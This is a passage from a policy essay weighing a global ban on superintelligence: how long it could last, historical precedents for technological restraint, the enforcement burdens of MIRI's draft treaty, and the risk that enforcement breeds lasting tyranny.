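*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett 2025) is less encouraging for supporters of a ban. Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the draft treaty and is not the Matthew Barnett who argues for faster AI, listed 36 innovations behind two leading open models. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more computing than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or with no more than eight H100 chips. He concludes that caps on computing alone wouldn't slow research dramatically and probably need to be combined with legal restrictions. His figures leave out failed experiments, so they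 understate how much computing the innovations took. But researchers who were short of chips would also learn to use them more efficiently. The two findings are compatible, because an idea can take little computing to discover and still be much more useful on a large computer.

The table shows how long a thousandfold gap would take to close under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Yearly gain | Time to close the gap |
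|---|---|---|
| Research continues as Ho and colleagues estimate | 6-fold | 3.9 years |
| The same, but half of the progress never happens | 2.4-fold | 7.7 years |
| Algorithms improve only as fast as Gundlach and colleagues found for small models | at most 1.5-fold | at least 16 years |
| Algorithms stand still, but computing gets cheaper at the rate Barnett cites | 1.3-fold | 26 years |
| Algorithms improve 99% more slowly than in the first row, and chips stand still | 1.02-fold | about 390 years |

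Even a ban that stopped 99% of the progress would therefore only stretch four years of progress over about four centuries. To last longer, it would have to stop almost all research of this kind and freeze the chip industry too.

Closing the gap would make a ban easier to break, but someone would still have to break it, and that might be a careless person working in secret, long before anyone knew how to build superintelligence safely. In the inequality, better algorithms lower q but may raise p<sub>1</sub>, the risk of building after the pause. Scher and colleagues admit that keeping their agreement for as long as necessary "may not be practical". They think world leaders might one day have to weigh the risk that a covert project succeeds against the risk of scrapping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

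### How a pause becomes permanent

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, however, Bostrom worries that a brief moratorium could become a "de facto permaban", or that governments could keep extending it without ever formally making it permanent.

Simple procrastination could make a ban permanent. A swimmer who has decided to go in may still balk at the cold water, although she knows the discomfort will soon pass. Bostrom calculates that someone who discounted the future at a steady rate would need a rate of about 50% per minute to behave this way. The people in charge of launching superintelligence might likewise postpone it each time the planned date arrived.

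A launch can be postponed forever even if nobody procrastinates. A council of healthy fifty-year-olds might conclude that waiting another twenty years is in their own interest. At seventy they would want to launch, but a new council of healthy fifty-year-olds would have replaced them and would also want to wait twenty years. If this kept happening, superintelligence would never be built, even though each council had made a sensible choice for itself. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this while several actors were able to launch. He worries more about cases where one actor dominates or an international body has wide discretion over the timing.

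A long list of conditions for lifting a ban increases the danger that it becomes permanent. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift their ban once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems, experts agree that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse exist, and a cautious, globally monitored project is ready to build superintelligence. They add that leaders may want to deal with unemployment, concentrated power and geopolitical instability first. If each of these seven conditions independently had a 90% chance of being met by 2060, the chance of meeting all seven would be only 48%.

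An expiry date would make a ban less likely to last forever, but governments can remove one. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Most people are glad they did, but the members of a treaty banning superintelligence could extend it indefinitely too.

### Three kinds of pause

The chance that a pause becomes permanent depends heavily on who is pausing. Bostrom compares a leading developer, a government and a group of governments.

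A developer that is ahead can spend some or all of its lead on extra precautions. Such a pause ends when a competitor catches up, unless the competitor also agrees to stop. It needs no new regulator and is unlikely to lead to relinquishment. Bostrom puts the leader's advantage at a few months at most, so the pause would be short.

A government moratorium can last longer, and Bostrom thinks its duration depends partly on how it begins. If officials impose it for practical reasons, they can lift it when those reasons no longer apply. If it comes from a mass movement that has made the idea of superintelligence shameful, it is more likely to outlast its purpose, because proposing to lift it would seem disgraceful. A rule that allowed superintelligence once it met a safety standard might be better in theory, but he doubts that governments could write the standard precisely enough.

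Bostrom thinks an internationally agreed prohibition is the kind of ban most likely to become permanent. If a global ban were tightly enforced, development would stop everywhere, so no foreign success could embarrass a government into changing its mind. Loose enforcement would avoid this, but would leave AI to secret programmes and the least cooperative states. He prefers a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

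Supporters of a long pause face a trade-off. A worldwide ban gives safety researchers the most time because no one can keep developing superintelligence in another country, but for the same reason it is the kind of pause most likely to become permanent.

### Guns, ships, reactors and genes

History offers some evidence about which forces are stronger. Japan is the most famous case of a country that turned away from a powerful weapon. Portuguese traders brought firearms there in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them by the thousand. From 1607 the Tokugawa shoguns, who had just unified the country, brought gunmaking under central control and limited production. Noel Perrin told this story in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), and later historians have objected that many guns remained in use, especially by farmers scaring animals off their crops. Still, military firearms advanced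 very little for more than two centuries, while one government ruled, the country was at peace, and foreign powers mostly left it alone. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rushed to rearm. A strict global ban on superintelligence would also need a single authority with no rivals, but there would be no outside power to end it.

China's Ming dynasty banned private overseas trade in 1371. The state itself sent seven enormous fleets across the Indian Ocean between 1405 and 1433, then stopped for good, largely because the voyages were expensive and it needed the money for the northern frontier. The ban on private trade drove merchants to smuggling and piracy, and the government relaxed it in 1567. The voyages were easy to give up because they brought the state little profit. AI is much more like the private trade, which was lucrative enough that people kept breaking the law.

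Nuclear power is the best modern example of stigma holding back a useful technology. After costs rose and opposition grew, American utilities ordered no new reactors between 1978 and 2008. Swedes voted in a 1980 referendum to phase theirs out, and it was thirty years before parliament decided to allow replacements. Stigma can therefore last a generation, and California's ban on new reactors has lasted longer. But France kept building reactors and came to get most of its electricity from them. Countries can also replace nuclear power by burning gas or buying electricity from their neighbours, whereas one without superintelligence might fear being conquered by a country that had it.

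After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, dozens of countries soon outlawed human reproductive cloning, and nobody is known to have cloned a person since. But cloning is a poor guide to AI, because hardly anyone has much to gain from cloning a person. A clone would be an ordinary baby with a high risk of health problems, and would give no country an advantage over its rivals.

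Restraint on editing the genes of human embryos failed much sooner. In December 2015 an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to make heritable changes until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the changes were appropriate. These conditions closely resemble those in the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Less than three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. A Chinese court sent him to prison, but he had already broken the norm with only a small team. A ban on superintelligence would be similarly fragile if better algorithms ever let a small team build it.

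In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms. In February 1975, at a conference at Asilomar in California, they replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous work. They wanted to resume their experiments and had set a date to discuss it, and laboratories could contain most of the risks. Many supporters of an AI pause also hope to resume development, but they have no agreed date, and many of them doubt that anyone could contain a superintelligence.

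Six past restraints, namely Japan's restrictions, the Ming ban on trade, the gap in American reactor orders, and the limits on cloning, embryo editing and recombinant DNA, lasted about 500 years in total, and five of them ended. That is one ending per century, or 1% a year. This matches the earlier example mostly by luck, since another choice of cases would give another figure, and Japan and China account for almost nine-tenths of the years. A global ban could last longer than any of these because it would have no outsiders, who did much to weaken the older ones. But superintelligence could bring more wealth and power than anything these restraints blocked, so the temptation to break the ban would also be greater.

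### Centuries or forever

For a ban to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly chance of ending would have to average about one in 1.4 million. Some 40,000 generations would have to keep the same conviction, or live under a regime that could maintain the ban without their support. Chips and algorithms would have to stop improving, or inspectors would have to control everything the improvements made possible. No state could be independent, and no settlers around other stars could be beyond the reach of the authorities on Earth. The ban would also have to survive every war, famine and revolution.

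No human institution has come close to lasting forever. Machines might, since they needn't age and their goals needn't change. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AI about as capable as people could keep institutions faithful to fixed goals for millions of years. A ban enforced with such AI could be much harder to end, but a ban strict enough to prohibit such AI would rule out the best means of making the ban permanent.

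A ban doesn't have to last that long to cost humanity superintelligence forever, however. It only has to last until some other catastrophe kills everyone. If the ban has a yearly chance h of ending, and background risk is b a year, the chance that the catastrophe comes first is

**b / (b + h)**

The table uses two of the background risks from the previous section, Stern's assumption of 0.1% a year and the superforecasters' 0.008%, and supposes that neither falls over time.

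| Yearly chance that the ban ends | Average length of the ban without a catastrophe | Chance that a catastrophe comes first, at 0.1% a year | At 0.008% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 1% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 100 years | 9% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 50% | 7% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 91% | 44% |

In the earlier example, someone who adds up lives could accept a pause with up to about an 11% chance of becoming permanent. A ban with a 1% yearly chance of ending just meets that limit at the higher background risk, provided it has no extra chance of becoming unbreakable. A ban that typically lasts a thousand years far exceeds the limit at the higher background risk but stays within it at the lower one.

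If humanity survives, a ban that lasts three centuries isn't permanent on an impersonal view. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom called even a delay of several million years "brief" on the cosmic scale. But if superintelligence could have prevented most deaths, the ban would still be an immense loss by any ordinary standard, because about 19 billion people would die over that time at today's rate.

For people alive today, a ban is permanent if it outlasts them. If a ban has a 1% chance of ending each year, someone with 40 years left to live has about a 67% chance of dying before it ends. On the earlier estimate, someone who counts only people alive today should accept at most about a 4% chance that a ten-year pause doesn't end in time to help them. The same ban can therefore be barely acceptable to someone who cares about the next billion years and far too long for someone who cares only about people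 alive now.

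## Whether enforcing a ban would itself endanger the future

A ban on superintelligence that relied on promises would threaten nobody's freedom, but any country or company could break it. In the inequality, such weak enforcement makes a pause less useful, because somebody careless may build superintelligence before it has become any safer. A ban strict enough to hold for centuries might need an authority that could watch everyone and that nobody could remove. Such an authority raises q, because it could make the pause permanent, and it also raises f if life under its rule is bad.

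Thiel's fear of a world government that monitors every keystroke concerns the second kind of ban. Whether he is right depends on what enforcement would require.

### What the draft treaty would require

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025 is detailed enough to show the burdens of enforcing a ban. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the same limits on computing.

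| Subject | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Training | Nobody may use more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train a model. Above 10<sup>22</sup>, American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in writing, on site. |
| Chips | Within 120 days, states must move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared buildings. They must update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. |
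| Factories | Inspectors follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared building. |
| Research | Nobody may conduct, fund, teach or publish prohibited research. |
| Suspicions | An accused state has five days to explain itself, and 24 hours to admit inspectors if the governing council calls for an inspection. |
| Leaving | A state that withdraws must give up its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. |

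Few private citizens would notice the limits on chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and they would have to run for a week to reach even the amount of computing at which monitoring begins. The limits would affect AI companies much more. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the draft allows.

The research restrictions are more intrusive. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal, but officials could interview people who used to do restricted research, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have some technical knowledge of AI. A small agency could monitor the companies' technical staff,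 but monitoring everyone with some technical knowledge would take something more like a secret police.

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and both countries would have to agree to every decision. A technical body would run it day to day, under a director whom the council appoints for four years and can dismiss.

Checking compliance would be easier with technology that doesn't exist yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that inspectors with physical access to data centres can often make up for the missing technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), an analysis from outside the institute, proposes six layers of verification, so that a ban need not depend on any one of them. It also notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows "challenge inspections"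 of suspicious sites, but that nobody had ever conducted one. The draft treaty takes its challenge inspections from that convention. Since the council acts by consensus, the United States and China could apparently each block an inspection on their own soil.

Great powers have resisted foreign inspectors before. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Soviet objections to on-site inspection delayed arms control during the Cold War, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and spying instead. Satellite images that reveal missile silos can't show what a chip is computing. As a compromise, the paper suggests that inspectors examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, to check for tampering with the remote monitors.

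### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Even if governments had closed physics departments and confiscated glass, cities would probably still have been destroyed.

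Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. In the semi-anarchic condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve problems that need every state to cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it.

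Bostrom thinks changing motives would give only partial protection, which leaves policing and global governance. To illustrate extreme policing, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI watches the recordings and alerts an officer if someone does anything suspicious. He calculates that covering the whole world would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world income.

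Bostrom admits that such powers could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority hunt down anyone who lives differently. If the wrong people captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", because they might never allow an alternative that exposed their failings. Even a surveillance system that a good government built and left switched off would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", because a worse government could switch it on. He suggests designing the system so that several independent bodies must consent before it operates. He also argues that a system built carefully in calm times might lower the risk of tyranny, because frightened governments would otherwise build a cruder one in a crisis. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers overall.

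The amount of computing needed to build superintelligence determines which of these powers a ban would need. If it takes thousands of expensive chips, only states and large companies can build it, and a good agreement between states might be enough. If a home computer can do it, superintelligence is much more like the bomb made of glass and a battery, and the ban would need something like the Panopticon.

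### Why a world tyranny might not fall

Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China became far less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. In his 2008 chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether this was luck. In a 2005 Econlib post, written while he was preparing the chapter, he explains that a totalitarian state lasts only if each new leader still believes in the system. But a state with freer rivals must let its future leaders learn about the outside world, or it will fall behind. They then see how much better other people live, and lose faith. A totalitarian world government wouldn't have this problem, because it would have no rivals to compete with or be compared to. Caplan therefore most fears movement towards world government and technology that helps solve the problem of succession.

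Caplan's chapter, which he quotes in another Econlib post (2008), puts the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more at 5%. He worries that exaggerated fears of doomsday might provide the excuse for such a government, and warns that "unification itself is the greater threat". 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the risk much lower, since most long-lasting tyrannies wouldn't last forever. But it presents Caplan's 5% as an estimate for perpetual tyranny, when he meant a thousand years or more, so the two may disagree less than it seems. Both estimates are guesses, and Caplan said he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility.

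The draft treaty would not create the government that Caplan describes. Its technical body would have inspectors but no army, and people in one country could still see how people in another lived. The United States and China would remain rivals, and each could veto council actions that the other wanted. Their mistrust would make it hard to turn the agreement into a tyranny, though it also makes such an agreement hard to negotiate. The danger would grow if the two stopped being rivals, or if one came to dominate the other and took over the whole system of registers, inspectors and off-switches.

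### War over a suspected violation

The draft explicitly allows a member to sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres if there is credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence, even in a country that never signed. Force is supposed to be a last resort. The attacker must explain publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop, and may not annex territory or change the regime. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition.

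Each member would judge the evidence for itself, and the council would review an attack only afterwards. Evidence of this kind can be badly wrong. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003, saying it was hiding weapons of mass destruction, but found no stockpiles. Mistakes would be easy with AI too, because a data centre running a permitted model may look much like one training a forbidden model when seen from outside.

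Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Attacking a suspected Chinese or American project would be far more dangerous. Suppose a grave accusation against one of these countries came up once a decade, and one in a hundred of these disputes led to nuclear war. The risk would then be 0.1% a year, or about 3% over thirty years. Such a war probably wouldn't cause extinction, but it could kill hundreds of millions of people and would almost certainly end the agreement.

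A race to build superintelligence could also cause a war. A country that expected its rival to gain a permanent advantage might bomb the rival's data centres to prevent it. Without the ban, it would have no inspectors to reassure it and no five days to hear an explanation. So the ban adds to the risk of war only if the disputes it creates are more dangerous than the ones it prevents. Good inspections would reduce the risk, because states would have to guess less about what their rivals were doing.

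Destroying more chips would also help. Scher and colleagues think that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. Other states would then have time to negotiate before considering force, and inspectors would have less to watch. A ban that removes more hardware can therefore need less surveillance, so a stricter ban isn't always a greater threat to freedom. Scher and colleagues decided against this option, however, because people would lose the benefits of today's AI.

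### What armies and inspectors would keep

Armies and intelligence agencies will want to keep foreign inspectors out of their data centres. The draft doesn't exempt them, but it allows automated checks to replace some physical access at sensitive sites. If those checks were weak, the strongest AI might remain only in the least accountable parts of government. Generals and spies would then have abilities that journalists, courts and opposition parties lacked, while everyone else believed the ban was universal.

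The enforcers would also have great power when the ban ended. If a single, globally monitored project then built superintelligence, as Scher and colleagues suggest, the council would decide when conditions were safe enough and could probably decide who took part. Its members might spend thirty years restraining everyone, themselves included, and then take sole control of superintelligence. For anyone worried about tyranny, the terms for ending a ban deserve at least as much scrutiny as the terms for inspecting chips.

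### Control of a few factories

Supporters of a ban can answer Thiel that nobody needs to monitor keystrokes when the dangerous equipment is so rare. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features, and two or three companies dominate the memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a few dozen sites could track nearly every new AI chip without entering anyone's home. Drugs and guns would be far harder to control this way because people can make both in small workshops.

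This is a good answer for as long as dangerous AI needs so many chips. But the computing needed falls every year, by a factor of three in the estimate Scher and colleagues use and by a factor of six in a newer estimate by Ho and colleagues.

Suppose the limit of 16 H100s is only just strict enough on the first day. To keep the same protection, inspectors would have to lower it as fast as the amount of computing needed fell. The table shows when they would have to start monitoring a single H100, and then a powerful gaming card with about a sixth of an H100's speed.

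| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Time until one H100 needs monitoring | Time until a gaming card does |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 1.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 3-fold | 2.5 years | 4.2 years |
| 3-fold, but restrictions on research prevent 99% of the progress | about 250 years | about 415 years |

Without restrictions on research, enforcing a ban would require inspecting people's homes within about five years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and say that doing so would be morally undesirable in any case. If the restrictions work almost perfectly, they can make home inspections unnecessary for centuries, but they also limit what some scientists may study and teach.

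Better AI causes a similar problem even if the number of chips stays the same. The draft mainly limits training, because in August 2025 the existing models didn't seem able to do much towards building superintelligence. By July 2026, employees of the leading companies were warning that AI might soon do most AI research. If it does, inspectors would also have to check what people use permitted models for, which means looking at their requests. Companies already do some of this to catch people who want help with biological weapons. A worldwide authority doing it would be much closer to what Thiel fears, and the later a ban begins, the more of this monitoring it would need.

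### What nuclear inspection shows

Inspectors can be intrusive and competent yet politically harmless. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites since the early 1960s and hasn't become a world government. It monitors more than 700 facilities and has over 1,400 surveillance cameras. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) credits it with uncovering undeclared enrichment facilities in Iran and discrepancies in North Korea's declarations.

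But the agency is harmless partly because it can't make anyone obey. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its bombs despite sanctions. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and they have bombs too. The world has survived these four failures, but Scher and colleagues think it wouldn't survive one unauthorised superintelligence. An agency that had to succeed every time would need more power than the nuclear inspectors have, so their good record is only partly reassuring. It is better evidence about a pause that could tolerate a few violations, perhaps because inspectors would catch violators who were still years from superintelligence.

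### Tyranny with superintelligence

Superintelligence might be a better tool for a tyrant than any inspectorate enforcing a ban. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse their agreement, but argue that the present course is worse because between one and ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. Caplan thinks succession and rival states brought down earlier tyrannies. Superintelligence could solve both problems, since a machine that never dies or changes its goals needs no successor, and a ruler who had one could overpower every rival state.

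A ban wouldn't remove all of this danger. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, whom 80,000 Hours quotes, thinks that advanced lie detection, autonomous weapons and sensors everywhere could make totalitarianism robust. None of these obviously needs superintelligence, and neither does the AI that monitors the recordings in Bostrom's Panopticon. A treaty that allowed people to keep today's models would also leave them available to police forces.

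The earlier example, in which a pause halves a 20% risk and never building loses 90% of the value, can include both routes to tyranny. Suppose the pause has a 5% chance of becoming permanent without tyranny, and a lasting tyranny is as bad as extinction. The pause is then worthwhile if enforcing it has less than about a 6.7% chance of leading to such a tyranny.

Suppose there is also a 10% chance that a superintelligence that spares humanity would let a few people rule it forever. If that chance would be the same after the pause, the limit stays at about 6.7%. If the pause would halve it, perhaps because governments used the time to agree on who would control the system, the limit rises to about 11%. Supporters of a ban therefore need to show that waiting would make such a tyranny less likely, not just that superintelligence could produce one. A council that kept the technology for itself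 might make tyranny more likely.

### Thirty years or for ever

As chips and algorithms improved, the enforcers would have to monitor smaller machines, restrict more kinds of research and look more closely at how people used permitted AI. Each year would also give somebody another chance to capture the enforcing institution. The table shows how that risk adds up. Its first row spreads Caplan's 5% evenly over a thousand years, though he was estimating the risk from every cause, not from a ban in particular. The second row assumes a yearly risk twenty times as high.

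| Yearly chance of lasting tyranny | Over 30 years | Over 300 years | Over 3,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 0.15% | 1.5% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

Under the example's 6.7% limit, a 30-year ban is acceptable in both rows, a 300-year ban only in the first, and a 3,000-year ban in neither. Someone who thinks enforcement is fairly dangerous can therefore support a ban of a few decades and still oppose one meant to last.

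An expiry date is the most obvious safeguard, but its value depends largely on who can stop the ban from expiring. The draft treaty has no end date. Its members would review it every three years, but only the council could amend it, and only by consensus. Either country could leave, but it would have to give up its large clusters and could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence. In practice, the ban would probably last until both countries agreed to end it.

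Suppose instead that they vote every ten years, and that each has a 90% chance of wanting to continue, independently of the other and of earlier votes.

| Rule | Chance that the ban reaches its 50th year | Chance that it reaches its 1,000th |
|---|---|---|
| It continues unless both vote to end it | 96% | 37% |
| It ends unless both vote to renew it | 43% | less than one in a billion |
| The same, but the first vote comes after 50 years | 100% | about two in a billion |

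Real votes wouldn't be independent, and no treaty is certain to last 50 years, but the comparison shows how much the voting rule matters. Under the second rule, the ban almost certainly won't become permanent, but it will probably end before safety researchers have had their 50 years. A long first term followed by renewals that both must approve avoids most of this problem.

Giving the ban an expiry date would create risks of its own. As the date approached, both countries would expect a race and might start preparing for it by stockpiling ordinary chips and training engineers. Either could also demand concessions in return for its vote to renew the ban. And if the ban lapsed before researchers knew how to control a superintelligence, countries would be free to build one anyway.

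Governments could reduce these harms by making the enforcers' powers expire while the prohibition continued. The draft already does this in a small way. In an emergency, the director may tighten the limits on computing or research immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The same rule could apply to each new kind of inspection. It could still fail, because legislators get used to the powers they are supposed to review. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance powers to expire in 2005, but Congress later made 14 of them permanent and kept extending the other two until they lapsed in 2020.

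Conditions for lifting a ban protect people only if someone impartial decides when the conditions have been met. A separate scientific panel, with members from countries outside the council, would be a better judge than inspectors whose jobs depend on the ban or companies that expect to get rich when it ends. The council would have to give up some of its control to such a panel.

The body that enforces a ban would be more dangerous than the prohibition itself, especially if it could extend its own powers, exempt its members' armies, or keep superintelligence for itself when the ban ends. Negotiators can limit all three risks in the text of a treaty. For a few decades, inspectors could probably enforce the ban by watching chip factories, large data centres and a fairly small number of researchers, which most people would hardly notice. Negotiators can do much less about the dangers of a permanent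 ban, because a ban that must never fail needs enforcers who can monitor the technology wherever it spreads, probably including people's homes eventually.
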